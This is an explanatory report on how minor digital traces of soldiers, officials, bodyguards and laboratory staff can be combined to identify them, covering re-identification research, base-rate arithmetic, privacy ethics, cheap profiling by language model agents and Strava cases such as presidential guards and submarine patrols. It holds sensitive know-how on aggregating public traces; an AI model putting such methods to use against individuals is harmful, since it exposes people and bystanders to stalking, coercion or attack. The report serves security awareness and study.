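# Language model agents and the minor digital traces of soldiers, officials and laboratory staff

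## What digital traces are and who is exposed by them

A digital trace is a piece of data that a person's activity, device or associates leave where others can obtain it. Examples include logged runs, professional profiles, payments, photographs and the location records that phones send to app companies. Soldiers, officials, bodyguards, intelligence staff and the staff of sensitive laboratories (here called security personnel) leave digital traces much as everyone else does. Most of these traces reveal little individually, but several combined can reveal something that a navy or a laboratory meant to keep secret. Software built on language models can now do much of the work of combining them.

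In an invented example, a naval technician logs a run along the same harbour front most mornings until the runs stop on 3 March. Her public professional profile lists her job as maintaining a type of sonar that only two ships in that port carry. A week earlier, her brother posted a photograph of a family dinner with a caption about missing her until September. An outsider would learn little from any one of these traces, but together they suggest that one of the two ships sailed in early March for about six months. The inference could be wrong, since she might have broken an ankle or gone on a course. An observer who found the same gap in the runs of four of her shipmates would have much less reason to doubt it.

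Aggregation, also called the mosaic effect, means combining traces to reveal something that none of them shows alone. It produces a digital profile, a picture of one person or unit made from many traces. The U.S. Navy's glossary *OPSEC Terms* gives the example of a family that moves in next door. The car's number plate carries the abbreviation of a naval trade and rank, someone leaves each morning in uniform, and a Facebook page names a ship. From these details, a neighbour can work out that the sailor holds a high-level clearance and works with equipment for collecting signals intelligence.

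Some traces are metadata, which is data about a file, message or connection, such as its time, place or device, rather than its content. The brother's photograph shows a dinner table, but the file may also hold the date and the coordinates of the house. Repeated traces show a pattern of life, which is a person's or unit's regular places, times and contacts. The technician's missing runs were informative only because she had run so regularly before.

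*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts personal information by how much reasoning an outsider needs to obtain it. An email address on a staff page can be found with just a search engine. Other facts require attribute inference, which means deducing something the person never stated. For example, a writer who complains about waiting to make a "hook turn" on the way to work probably lives in Melbourne, where drivers make such turns. The deepest layer consists of conclusions that can be reached only by combining sources. In the paper's example, a researcher posts a conference's acceptance email with the name blanked out. The city that the platform displays and a remark about food near campus point to one university, and the conference's public list of papers supplies the name. Linking a pseudonymous account or an anonymised record to a real person in this way is called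 re-identification.

Intelligence services have long worked with material of this kind. *The INT of First Resort*, the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence's strategy for 2024 to 2026, defines open-source intelligence (OSINT) as intelligence drawn from publicly or commercially available information, which includes data that an adversary has to buy. The defender's counterpart is operations security (OPSEC), the practice of finding and protecting unclassified details that would help an adversary. According to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Understanding OPSEC* (2023), the US military coined the term during the Vietnam War, after it realised that the enemy was learning of operations in advance by piecing together unprotected information and predictable behaviour.

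### Who creates the traces

People did not necessarily publish the information in their digital profiles. Sorting traces by who created them shows who could have withheld each one.

| Who creates the trace | Examples | Who can hold it back |
|---|---|---|
| The person | Logged runs, professional profiles, posts, publications | The person, until someone copies it |
| Relatives and colleagues | Family photographs, tagged names, farewell and homecoming posts | The relative or colleague |
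| The employer's press office | Promotion notices, press releases, staff pages | The employer |
| Devices | Phone locations, photo metadata, position signals from ships and aircraft | The user in part, through settings; otherwise the app company or operator |
| Data brokers | Compiled records of addresses, purchases, interests and movements | The broker |

Security personnel can be exposed by what other people post, although the advice they receive concentrates on their own posts. *Information Environment* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, the audit body of Congress, notes that a malicious actor "does not care who releases the data". Even if the technician in the invented case had hidden her runs and trimmed her job title, her brother's caption would still have revealed the month of her return.

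Employers publish details about their staff for good reasons. Chen and colleagues describe universities, employers and community groups as unwitting enablers because they announce prizes and appointments to promote their work, see no sensitive detail in any single announcement, and are reluctant to take old pages down. A press office that checks each release separately can miss what it reveals when combined with earlier ones.

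Devices create traces even when nobody decides to publish anything. The U.S. Navy warns sailors that most smartphones add coordinates to photographs by default, a feature called geotagging. Phones, cars and household appliances also generate personal data that is sold to buyers including foreign adversaries, according to ODNI's *Intelligence Community Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024).

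Much of that trade runs through data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal data. They draw on sources such as public records, shop loyalty cards, warranty registrations and web browsing. A panel of outside advisers reporting to ODNI (2022) cited a US Federal Trade Commission finding that each source may give a broker only a few details about someone, which the broker then combines into a fuller profile. Anyone who buys such a profile therefore gets data that is already partly aggregated. Removing the names offers limited protection because a few places and times can be enough to single out one person. The panel also noted that a buyer can often use other purchased data to restore the names.

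### What an adversary wants from whom

An adversary tracking soldiers and sailors mostly wants to know where a unit is, when it moves and how many people went with it. Useful traces come from devices and families, and many soon stop being useful. A ship's position last month is of little use to someone planning to attack it, though it may help to establish what the ship normally does.

Officials' names, positions and speaking engagements are public because their work requires it. The sensitive information is their pattern of life, such as their route to the office, the hotel they stay in and the people they meet in private. Their bodyguards can also expose this information. Fitness-app data from a bodyguard's morning run can show where the official spent the night, as past exposures have demonstrated.

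Laboratory staff are exposed by the public records their careers require. Scientists need publications, author lists, conference talks and detailed professional profiles to get their next job, and these stay online for decades. Chen and colleagues chose computer science researchers as test subjects because their public records are large and reliable. Intelligence analysts already use these records. The US Department of Homeland Security told ODNI's advisers that its staff had searched a commercial database of academic papers and identified foreign researchers in the United States with previously unknown ties to their home countries' militaries. Other governments can search for American authors in the same way. Many staff at AI laboratories are exposed to such searches because they publish under their own names while having access to valuable models and code.

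An adversary usually wants access to a laboratory's systems or knowledge, and often seeks it through a person. *Social-HUMINT* (Casoria and Romano, 2026) compiles eight documented campaigns that began with research on social media. North Korean groups posed as recruiters and drew software developers and defence staff into fake hiring processes that delivered malicious software. Another North Korean group and an Iranian one invented journalists and researchers to win the trust of academics, policy experts and political figures. A job title and a list of former colleagues are enough to make such an approach plausible, including when a foreign intelligence service uses a job offer as a first step towards recruiting a spy.

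Coercion requires different information, such as debts, an affair, a medical condition or the school a child attends. People seldom put these on a professional profile. They are more likely to turn up in purchased data or in a relative's posts, and they concern a junior clerk as much as a general. Casoria and Romano argue that a person's true exposure is what others can infer rather than what the person posts. That seems right for coercion, since someone who posts carefully may still be easy to pressure.

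### What a language model agent can take over

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text that can interpret and produce writing, and often images too. A language model agent is a language model that plans and carries out several steps with tools such as web search, whereas a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying such systems, adds to this definition that the agent keeps a record of its progress and can act without a human approving every step.

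The practical difference lies in the loop. The agent runs a search, reads what comes back, notes what is new, and uses that to choose the next search. A human OSINT analyst works in much the same way, and an agent can take over four parts of the job:

- Reading unstructured text. Older software coped with tables and fixed page layouts, whereas a language model can extract an employer or a home town from a rambling forum post.
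- Searching, including the choice of what to look for next.
- Cross-checking, for instance whether two pages concern the same person or two people with the same name.
- Summarising the findings as a profile that someone else can use.

Evidence for these abilities is uneven. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies and found 14 that dealt mainly with collecting information, 12 with analysing it and 6 with verifying it. More than twenty named hallucination, the confident statement of something false, as a concern. Only one measured its rate in a complete open-source intelligence system, and it reported 4% under favourable conditions. Results also depend heavily on how a test is designed. In one study GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 91% on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity,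 while human experts averaged 72%. In another, which followed the workflow of threat analysts, no model wrote reports that analysts would accept. Those models are now old and their scores are a poor guide to current agents, but a high score on an easy format such as multiple choice is still weak evidence that an agent can do the job.

### How researchers score an agent

Precision is the share of an agent's answers that are correct. Recall is the share of all findable targets that the agent correctly finds. Suppose an investigator could in principle identify the people behind 100 pseudonymous accounts. If an agent offers a name for 50 of the accounts and 45 of the names are right, its precision is 90% and its recall is 45%. Raising precision tends to lower recall, because an agent that answers only when the evidence is strong will make fewer mistakes but miss more people.

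The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. It reflects the developer's safeguards more than the model's skill, so a product that refuses most requests may still use a model that could fulfil them.

All of these figures depend on which people the agent searches. The base rate is the share of searched cases in which a true match exists. In many experiments it is 100% by design, but in real searches it can be tiny. For example, 1,000 people might log runs near a port, ten of whom serve on the ship that interests an observer. An agent that correctly picks out nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the other 990 produces about 19 names, more than half of them wrong. These errors matter little to someone sending fake job offers, who loses almost nothing by writing to ten wrong people, but someone planning an attack on one official needs the correct address.

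### Greater ability or lower cost

If an agent assembles an accurate profile of the naval technician, it may have found something that a skilled analyst could not. Or it may have found, for a few dollars, what any competent analyst would have found in an afternoon, and be able to repeat the work for every sailor in the port. The evidence on language model agents has to show which is happening.

Cheaper surveillance is a serious matter even when it reveals nothing new. In 2012 the US Supreme Court ruled on a case in which police had fixed a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and followed it for 28 days. A large enough team of officers could have seen everything the tracker recorded, but Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical", because long surveillance was so expensive that police rarely attempted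 it. *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) puts the cost of one FBI agent on foot at about $50 an hour and that of a covert team of five at about $250. IAPP's *Tracking equipment keeps getting cheaper, study finds* quotes Soltani's figure that a GPS device was 28 times cheaper than having officers follow the suspect.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* that language models mainly change the price of identifying people. Their agents used clues that a skilled investigator would recognise, and each profile cost between $1 and $4. Prices this low remove the protection of "practical obscurity", their term for the assumption that unmasking someone is possible but too expensive to do widely.

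If agents only reduce the work needed to draw inferences that experts could already make, existing OPSEC advice about which details are dangerous remains sound, but it now has to reach people whom no foreign service would previously have assigned an analyst to for even an afternoon, such as junior technicians and their brothers. If agents also draw inferences that experts miss, the advice is incomplete, because some details that security officers now clear for release are not safe. To distinguish between these cases, a study needs to give skilled people enough time to work on the same targets as the agents. A human team that stops after twenty minutes is a poor benchmark for what people can find.

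The line between making an inference easier and making it newly possible is not perfectly sharp. A gap in one technician's logged runs is weak evidence that the crew has sailed, but the same gap across forty crew members is strong evidence. An analyst could check forty people by hand, but could hardly check every crew in every port each week. When an inference depends on comparing many people at once, a large enough reduction in effort amounts to a new ability.

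## Why a few minor traces can identify a person

A trace that fits thousands of people can help identify one of them, because each additional trace rules out most of the people who still fit. In 1990 the average US postcode held about 8,500 people, and roughly as many Americans shared any given date of birth. Yet most people shared their combination of postcode, date of birth and sex with no one else. Studies of census tables, film ratings and phone records have measured how often a few details fit only one person.

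### How often a few facts fit only one person

Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, estimated that 87% of the US population, or 216 million of 248 million people, were likely to be unique in their combination of five-digit postcode, sex and date of birth. The share fell to 53% with town in place of postcode, and to 18% with county. Sweeney worked from 1990 census counts rather than individual records. For each postcode, she compared the number of people in each age band with the number of possible combinations of sex and birth date. For ages 19 to 24, there are 2 × 365 × 6 = 4,380 combinations. If a postcode had no more than 4,380 residents of that age, she counted all of them as likely to be unique, and if it had more, she counted none.

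That rule overstates uniqueness, because some residents will share a combination even when there are enough for everyone to have their own. If 4,000 residents were spread at random across the 4,380 combinations, only about 40% would have a unique one, but the rule counts all 4,000. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, used a formula that allows for shared birthdays and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. He could not explain the gap because he lacked details of Sweeney's method, but her counting rule probably accounts for part of it. The lower figure still covers most Americans. When Golle replaced the full birth date with the year alone, the unique share dropped to 0.2%.

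Census facts distinguish soldiers on a large base less well than they distinguish civilians. Golle found that a 21-year-old man at Camp Pendleton, a Marine Corps base in California, shared his sex, age and postcode with 4,099 others. Adding his full date of birth would still leave about eleven candidates. A marine's job, habits or family is more likely to set him apart.

*Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that a few film ratings can single out a person's record in a dataset without names. Netflix had removed the names from about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers and published them for a contest to improve its recommendations. The researchers' program scored every record by how well it fitted the few ratings an attacker might know, giving more weight to rarely rated films. It accepted the best match only if it scored well above the second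 best. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days singled out 68% of subscribers. Eight ratings singled out 99%, even when two of the eight were wrong and the dates were up to two weeks off. The method tolerated such errors because most subscribers' records were not similar to anyone else's.

Sweeney called a combination such as postcode, sex and birth date a quasi-identifier. A data publisher using this concept can list the dangerous fields and make them less precise. Narayanan and Shmatikov rejected any fixed list because anything an attacker knows about someone, even a film that person mentioned to a colleague, can help to identify them. Security advice that only lists forbidden details has the same weakness.

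The best-known result on movement comes from a 2013 study of 1.5 million people's phone records by Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues. Four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95% of those people, according to *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021). To measure this, researchers draw a few points at random from one person's trail and check whether any other trail contains them all. The points can be coarse. In the 2021 study's own data, each gave only the hour and an area of about one square kilometre.

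Farzanehfar and colleagues' model estimated that four points would single out 93% of people in a dataset of 60 million. The minimum they could prove, assuming that people's trails are independent of one another, was 22%. Sceptics had argued that uniqueness would vanish in larger datasets, and one estimate put it at 1% among about 20 million people. When Farzanehfar and colleagues tried that estimate's method on their own data, using two points per person, it predicted that 30% of a million people would be unique, but the true figure was about 70%. The share also varies from place to place. In phone data from Shenzhen, *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* found that four points singled out nearly 75% of people.

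### Unique does not mean named

These percentages describe how often only one record fits, not how often an observer can tell whose it is. ITIF's *33 Bits of Nonsense* (2011), a sceptical essay from a US technology think tank, likens this to the difference between "I've seen you before" and "that's Bob". To put a name to the record, an observer needs a second source that contains both names and some of the same facts. Sweeney bought such a source for $20, the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which gave each voter's name, address, birth date and sex.

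When the second source is incomplete, many people with unique records cannot be named. Schneier (2013), in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data*, describes a later test by Sweeney's team on volunteers who had given their DNA to a research project. About 579 of them had supplied their postcode, birth date and sex, and the team could name 241, or 42%. The project confirmed that 97% of the names were right, allowing for nicknames. Narayanan and Shmatikov compared the Netflix records with the public ratings of a few dozen users of the film site IMDb and found only two strong matches, which they presented as a proof of concept. Later accounts have blurred the distinction between having a unique record and being named. Farzanehfar and colleagues, for example, write that the Netflix study showed that close to 90% of people could be "re-identified".

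A match can also be false, because someone outside the dataset may fit just as well. Some statisticians and companies argue that this gives everyone in a partial dataset plausible deniability. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye tested this argument in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (2019), using a model that estimates how likely a particular match is to be correct. They applied it to William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts whose medical record Sweeney had found from his postcode, sex and birth date. The model gave a 58% chance that Weld was unique on those details and a 77% chance that the match was correct. The second figure is higher because a guess between two people who fit equally well is still right half the time. Adding his number of children, five, would have raised the chance of a correct match to 99.8%, leaving almost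 no deniability.

Security personnel often supply the second source themselves, since professional profiles and staff pages list names by employer. An observer who wants only a ship's sailing date may not need names, since a gap shared by several running logs can suggest when the ship left.

### Counting information in bits

Information theory offers a way to compare traces by measuring identifying information in bits. A fact true of a share *p* of people supplies −log₂ *p* bits, so a fact true of half the population supplies one bit and a fact true of a quarter supplies two. Each bit halves the number of candidates, so singling out one person among *N* takes log₂ *N* bits, or about 33 bits for a world of 8 billion people and about 12 for a base of 5,000.

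Rare facts provide the most identifying information. The digital rights group EFF calculates in a primer that knowing someone's birthday without the year provides 8.5 bits, knowing that they live in Moscow provides 9.3, and knowing that they live in a Louisville postcode with 452 residents provides 23.8.

This is why an employer's name matters so much. Learning that someone works at the base of 5,000 people cuts the candidates from 8 billion to 5,000, which supplies about 20.6 bits, nearly two thirds of the total needed. About twenty unrelated facts, each true of half the world, would narrow the candidates by a similar amount. A handful of minor traces can supply the remaining 12 bits. The table shows this for the invented naval technician from the previous section, using invented figures for her base.

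| What the observer learns | People who still fit | Bits if unrelated to the earlier facts | Bits actually gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| She works at the base | 5,000 | 20.6 | 20.6 |
| She maintains one type of sonar | 40 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| She is a woman, like one in five at the base | 8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| She runs by the harbour in the morning, like one in ten at the base | 4 | 3.3 | 1.0 |

Four people still match, although the third column adds up to more than 33 bits, which would be enough to identify her if the traces were independent. The sonar crew in this example starts work late, so half of them run in the morning, and learning that she does too rules out far fewer people than it would elsewhere on the base. Correlated traces overlap in this way, and some add no information at all. EFF points out that a star sign is worth 3.6 bits to someone who knows nothing else about a person, but nothing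 to someone who already knows the birthday. Likewise, a sailor's home port adds nothing if the observer already knows the base. Narayanan and Shmatikov warn that the information from each film a person has watched cannot simply be added up either, because the same people tend to watch certain films.

Correlated facts add less identifying information on average than independent ones, but an unusual combination can add more. Sweeney described a Chicago postcode that consisted mainly of a retirement community. Being under 65 does almost nothing to identify an American in general, but fewer than twelve residents of that postcode were under 65. A security officer who judges each detail by how common it is nationally would miss such a case.

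Bits are also a poor guide to how often identification succeeds in a large pool, because an average hides how unevenly people cluster. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, give the example of a technique that correctly identifies 99% of people in a pool of 100 and 80% in a pool of 1,000. Their model forecasts only about 21% in a pool of 10,000. The model includes a measure of uneven clustering, and it predicted success much better than rules of thumb based on bits alone.

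### When most matches are wrong

So far the person sought has been somewhere in the data. Often the searcher does not know whether that is so, and an agent's precision then depends heavily on the base rate. Let *b* be the base rate, *r* the share of people with a match whom the agent matches correctly, and *f* the share of people without a match to whom it wrongly assigns one. Then:

Precision = (*b* × *r*) ÷ (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

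Suppose an agent correctly matches 60% of the people who have a match and wrongly matches 5% of those who have none. The table shows the results of running it on 10,000 cases.

| Base rate | Correct matches | Wrong matches | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in two | 3,000 of 5,000 | 250 of 5,000 | 92% |
| One in a hundred | 60 of 100 | 495 of 9,900 | 11% |

The agent is equally skilled in both rows, but in the second, people without a match outnumber the others by 99 to one.

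Lermen and colleagues use a fuller formula that also counts cases where a person has a true match but the agent picks someone else. If this happened to 10% of people with a match, the agent's precision would fall from 92% to 80% at the higher base rate. It would hardly change at the lower base rate, because nearly all the errors there come from people with no match.

A search of a whole population for a few security personnel probably resembles the second row. To reach 90% precision there while still finding 60 of the 100, the agent would have to cut its rate of wrong matches from 5% to about 0.07%, or one in 1,500. Alternatively, it could answer only when the evidence is very strong. In Lermen and colleagues' tests, a language model system that did this still found some correct matches when true matches were extremely rare.

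A second check also helps. If it keeps 90% of the correct matches and only 5% of the wrong ones, the 555 names shrink to about 79, 54 of them correct, and precision rises from 11% to 69%. This works only if the second check uses different evidence. If both rely on the same job title and the same town, a wrong person who passed the first check will probably pass the second.

Someone searching for one particular official already has a name, an employer and usually a photograph, and wants to know which account or phone trail belongs to that person. The base rate is then the chance that the official appears in the data at all, which may be high for a widely used service. The searcher can also spend days checking one candidate. But an agent that finds 60% of people has a 40% chance of missing this official, and the searcher can't substitute someone else. A mass search avoids this problem because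 any sixty members of a crew may be as useful as any other sixty.

Wrong matches also harm people who have nothing to do with the target. The 495 people wrongly matched in the example would tend to resemble the personnel sought. They might be neighbours of the base, former employees or people with the same name. A bystander whom a foreign service mistakes for an intelligence officer could be questioned or arrested on a trip abroad and never learn why. The searcher has little reason to prevent this, since someone else suffers the consequences. A wrong match can harm the target too. If Sweeney had picked the wrong record, she would have attached a stranger's diagnoses to Weld's name, and the stranger's medical history would have drawn attention meant for a governor.

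### Whether combining public facts can wrong someone

Matching traces to the right person raises a moral question even when every trace was public. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that privacy depends on whether information flows in ways that suit the setting it came from. As Chen and colleagues summarise it, any flow has a sender, a recipient, a subject, a type of information and a transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information is passed on. Breaking the setting's norms for any of these can violate privacy, even if the information was never secret.

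The technician's brother wrote his caption as family news for friends. An observer who uses it to work out a ship's movements gets a new kind of information from it, for a purpose the brother never had in mind. Chen and colleagues see the main breach in such cases as one of limited purpose, because a stranger uses information for a reason other than the one for which people or institutions released it.

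There is some evidence that people feel wronged when information about them is compiled. Chen and colleagues analysed the reaction to a social media post about AI search tools that had compiled information on students. The post drew more than 13,000 likes and 2,159 comments, many from people who felt violated and helpless, although the students' names and schools were often already public. The reaction shows that some people object to this practice, but the commenters are not a representative sample of the public, so it can't establish how many do.

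The opposing view is that people have no such claim over public data. Anyone may read a public fact, so anyone may read two together. Journalists and historians routinely combine public facts, and a general right against this would obstruct their work. ITIF does not go that far, but it argues that privacy law should prohibit harmful acts, such as health insurers discriminating against people with certain conditions, rather than control the flow of data.

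Narayanan and Shmatikov considered a version of this objection, asking why someone who rates films publicly on IMDb, often under a real name, would care about the privacy of his film ratings. They answered that he had chosen which opinions to reveal. Matching his IMDb ratings to his Netflix record exposed ratings he had given only to Netflix, from which they could infer his politics. The match would also be hard to undo, because if he later opened an account under a new pseudonym and mentioned the same films, an observer could trace that account to him. The example does not fully answer the objection, however, because it depended on Netflix releasing data that its customers thought private.

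The argument that public data is free to combine is strongest when one person published every piece and could have foreseen the result. It is much weaker for the technician, who never published a sailing date and whose brother supplied one of the pieces. Contextual integrity can also be hard to apply because it relies on shared norms, which people may not yet have for a practice as new as cheap automated profiling. It can still allow the journalist's work, though, because the norms of public office permit scrutiny that those of family news do not.

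Under both approaches, it is wrong for a stalker to use a profile to find someone's home, but the approaches differ over a profile that someone has compiled and not yet used. A law that punishes only harmful acts would not punish compiling it, so an official whose home address it contains would have to rely on a penalty imposed after an attack.

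## Fitness app cases involving soldiers, sailors and bodyguards

Most of the known cases in which security personnel revealed sensitive information by exercising involve Strava, an app that people use to record runs and rides with a phone or watch and share them. The company claimed 180 million active users at the end of 2025. A new profile is public unless its owner changes the setting, and it can show a name, an age and years of routes with their start and end points. The app also shows who else has exercised along the same route. If only soldiers or bodyguards can reach that route, an outsider can use the feature to identify those who exercise there. Sébastien Bourdon and Antoine Schirer, two French freelance journalists, told a parliamentary inquiry under oath that they built their investigations on this feature (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 12*, 2026).

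### From secret places to named people

The first case to attract wide notice involved a heatmap that Strava had published, a world map combining all its users' recorded activity without naming anyone. In 2018 people realised that they could use it to find secret bases by looking for places "where there should be no people running", according to Schneier (2024) in *Tracking World Leaders Using Strava*. Nathan Ruser, then a 20-year-old student, and other independent analysts pointed out American outposts in Iraq and Syria, CIA compounds in Somalia and British bases in the Falklands, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network's *Running Into Open Secrets*. Besides revealing the locations of bases, which anyone could check against satellite photographs, the heatmap showed which paths people inside them used most.

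Strava's chief executive at the time answered questions about privacy and explained how the company had changed its settings. The Pentagon restricted the use of fitness trackers by military and security staff the same year, according to Computing's *World leaders’ locations exposed through Strava running app*. In the Dutch lower house, the Tweede Kamer, a defence spokesperson asked the minister how many soldiers used Strava and similar apps.

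Later investigators identified people as well as places. In 2020 Bourdon and Schirer, working for the French news site Mediapart, found more than 800 French soldiers who had served on operations abroad, over 200 of them in special forces. The same year, Nick Waters of Bellingcat, a group that investigates using public sources, identified 14 members of the SAS, a British special forces regiment. In 2022 the Israeli organisation FakeReporter revealed a weakness in the app that had exposed about 100 people at six secret Israeli bases.

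Searches of this kind can also leave traces. In October 2024 Omer Benjakob, a reporter at the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, noticed a user who claimed to be from Texas and had supposedly run on 30 Israeli military bases within four days. He alerted the army, which took the matter seriously. The user was actually Bourdon and Schirer, who were researching soldiers fighting in Gaza. The Israelis had detected the search but had not identified the searchers. Benjakob learned who they were only because he wrote to congratulate them on their published article.

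### The bodyguards of three presidents

Bourdon and Schirer's best-known work, published in the French newspaper Le Monde in October 2024, concerned the guards of Emmanuel Macron, Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin. The guards' runs were public, and the news had covered most of the presidents' trips. The journalists started from places where hardly anyone except guards would run, such as Macron's weekend residence outside Paris. A script written by Schirer then mapped all the activities on each promising profile, and the two compared the map with the president's known travels. To confirm a match, they looked for photographs of the same person standing next to the president. Some guards had made this step easier by using their real names on Strava and listing their employer on LinkedIn.

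They identified 26 American agents, 12 French ones and 6 Russian ones. The American search began with about 150 profiles of people who had run at the Secret Service's training ground in Maryland, so only about one in six were on Biden's protection team. Without the second stage of checking, most of the people on the list would have been wrongly identified as members of that team, even though the starting place was about as selective as an observer could hope for.

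The pair used the French guards' runs to work out where some of the guards lived and, on ten occasions, which hotel Macron would use before he got there. They also showed that he had spent a private weekend in Honfleur, a seaside town in Normandy, in 2021. Schirer did not tell the inquiry how many trips they had examined to get the ten, or whether they had named any hotel before the president arrived. The timing matters because reconstructing a forecast from old, dated runs is easier than making one. They also found that Putin's guards had run at a Black Sea palace he denies owning, which is good evidence that his protection service worked there but weaker evidence about who owns it.

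The Secret Service told Le Monde that it did not believe anyone's protection had suffered, as Corbet (2024) reported for the Associated Press. It said agents may not use such devices on duty, but it does not ban personal use of social media off duty. That rule does not cover the exposure Le Monde found, because a guard who runs from the hotel before a shift is off duty but still shows where the president is staying. The French protection service declined to talk, but its head used "reply to all" on an internal email, which sent Le Monde's staff the remark that athletes were better than alcoholics. Strava put the responsibility on users and said it expected people in sensitive jobs to use the privacy controls.

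In March 2025, Jean-Hugues Roy of the Quebec newspaper La Presse used a bodyguard's runs to find where Justin Trudeau, who had just left office as Canada's prime minister, had stayed on his travels. From 46 of those runs, Roy also found what may have been Trudeau's usual jogging route. The same concern arose over the guards of Sweden's prime minister in July 2025, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

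### What a gap in a submariner's runs reveals

A sailor cannot upload a run from a submerged submarine, and Le Monde's report of January 2025 used the resulting gaps in exercise records. France's nuclear missile submarines sail from Île Longue, a base near Brest. Over ten years, more than 450 Strava users had recorded exercise there, many without a pseudonym, according to the Deccan Herald. When Schirer plotted activities by date instead of by place, he and Bourdon noticed users with breaks of about two months.

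One of these users had logged 16 activities in January 2023 and ran beside the submarines' moorings on 3 February. The EurAsian Times reports that he then recorded nothing until 25 March, and that two other users stopped and resumed at about the same times. Le Monde inferred that the three had been on patrol together. One of them later joked online that it was hard to exercise again after more than two and a half months in a "poo box", and added bubbles and a diving mask. The gap from 3 February to 25 March is only 50 days, so he may have exaggerated, or the retellings may have mixed up two patrols.

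An observer can learn more from a gap in a sailor's logged runs than from a single run. A run in the harbour shows that the sailor was ashore that morning, but the start and end of a gap suggest when the vessel left and when it came back. A gap is stronger evidence if the person used to run often, as the invented naval technician did. If someone's runs fall at random and average one a month, there is about a 19% chance of seeing none for 50 days. At 16 a month, the chance is below one in a hundred billion. Real runners are less random than this calculation assumes, but something must have stopped the man at Île Longue from running.

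As with the technician, an injury could explain his gap alone, but it is unlikely to explain three matching gaps. A course that all three men attended could explain them. An observer who searches hundreds of profiles over ten years will also find some gaps that match by coincidence, especially around summer holidays. The combination of the matching dates, the last run at the moorings and the joke made a patrol the likely explanation.

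In *Strava*, a written question, the deputy Gosselin asked the armed forces ministry what it was doing about such leaks. The ministry replied in March 2025 that press reports could at most date a submarine's movement afterwards, and could not predict it or show its purpose or route. It added that submarines leave Brest on the surface under protection, and that a departure may be for a technical trial, an exercise or a patrol. The navy told Le Monde that the base bans mobile phones, but that smartwatches might have got past security.

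The ministry is right about the route and that a gap becomes visible only after the boat has gone. It is less convincing about the purpose, because seven weeks is a long absence for a trial. Several years of gaps might also show a pattern that an observer could use to predict future absences. Bourdon told the inquiry that anyone could learn the rhythm of the patrols this way, but he did not describe making a forecast that came true.

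### The aircraft carrier Charles de Gaulle

In March 2026 a single run logged on a fitness app revealed the position of the Charles de Gaulle, France's only aircraft carrier. Macron had publicly ordered the ship from the Baltic to the Mediterranean on 3 March because of the war with Iran. Ten days later a naval officer ran about seven kilometres on deck and posted the run to a public profile. Task & Purpose's *French sailor goes running, reveals flagship’s location via fitness app* (2026) describes how Le Monde used the coordinates to place the ship near Cyprus, about 100 km from Turkey, and then consulted satellite images. According to Gizmodo, an image taken about an hour after the run showed the carrier about six kilometres away. A ship travelling at just over three knots covers that distance in an hour, so the two positions are consistent.

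The Maritime Executive notes that the officer may have been aboard one of the escort ships, though this makes little difference to anyone looking for the whole group. Le Monde had also followed the same man through his profile in February, first off the Cotentin peninsula in northern France and then ashore in Copenhagen, and it found at least one more public profile that revealed a ship's position. Bourdon told the inquiry that he and Schirer had needed no more than 24 hours, a computer and an internet connection to find the carrier.

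Privacy Guides' *French Aircraft Carrier Located in Real Time Via Fitness App* (2026) quotes the French general staff's reply that the officer's behaviour "does not comply with current guidelines", of which it regularly reminds sailors, and that the command would take appropriate measures. How much harm the run could have done depends on who was looking for the ship. Task & Purpose points out that a carrier is not especially hard to track. A state with its own satellites might have saved a few hours of searching, while a militia without satellites would have gained more. In *StravaLeaks*, a written question of April 2026, the deputy Guedj argued that revealing the ship's exact position in real time was a serious weakness, even though everyone knew it was in the region, because attackers had recently struck French military interests there.

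### Counting the people at military bases

In April 2026 The i Paper, a British daily, reported on 519 people who had logged exercise inside restricted military sites since January. the5krunner's *Strava Exposes 519 UK Military Personnel at Nuclear Bases* (2026), a blog post about the investigation, lists officers, contractors, intelligence staff and relatives among them. Layton reported for the radio station LBC that 110 of the 519 had run at Faslane in Scotland, the home port of Britain's nuclear missile submarines, and that the newspaper's reporters traced one person to a particular submarine. The reporters also used linked profiles to work out home addresses.

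An official spokesperson replied that the government takes the security of its personnel "very seriously" and constantly reviews its guidance. Sky News' *'It beggars belief'* (2026) adds that staff at Akrotiri in Cyprus and on Diego Garcia, two bases Iran had targeted during the war, were also identifiable. V2 Radio's *'It beggars belief'* (2026) reports that Ben Obese-Jecty, a member of parliament and former army officer, criticised the exposure and said he had locked down his own profile long before he entered politics.

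The table lists the British figure alongside four others, which come from *Strava Tracks 18,000 French Military Personnel* (Kis); *Thousands of Belgian military personnel share sensitive data via running app Strava* (The Brussels Times, 2026); *Strava Is Still Exposing US Troop Locations in the Middle East* (Smith, 2026); and *Data of 900 Dutch soldiers leaked through fitness app Strava* (NL Times, 2025).

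| Forces or sites | Number found | Whom the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| French sites at home and abroad | 18,599 | Strava users active at about 100 sites, followed over two years |
| Belgian and NATO sites in Belgium | About 4,000 | Service members who had logged exercise at six sites since 2014 |
| US bases in the Middle East | More than 1,300 | Users who posted workouts from the bases |
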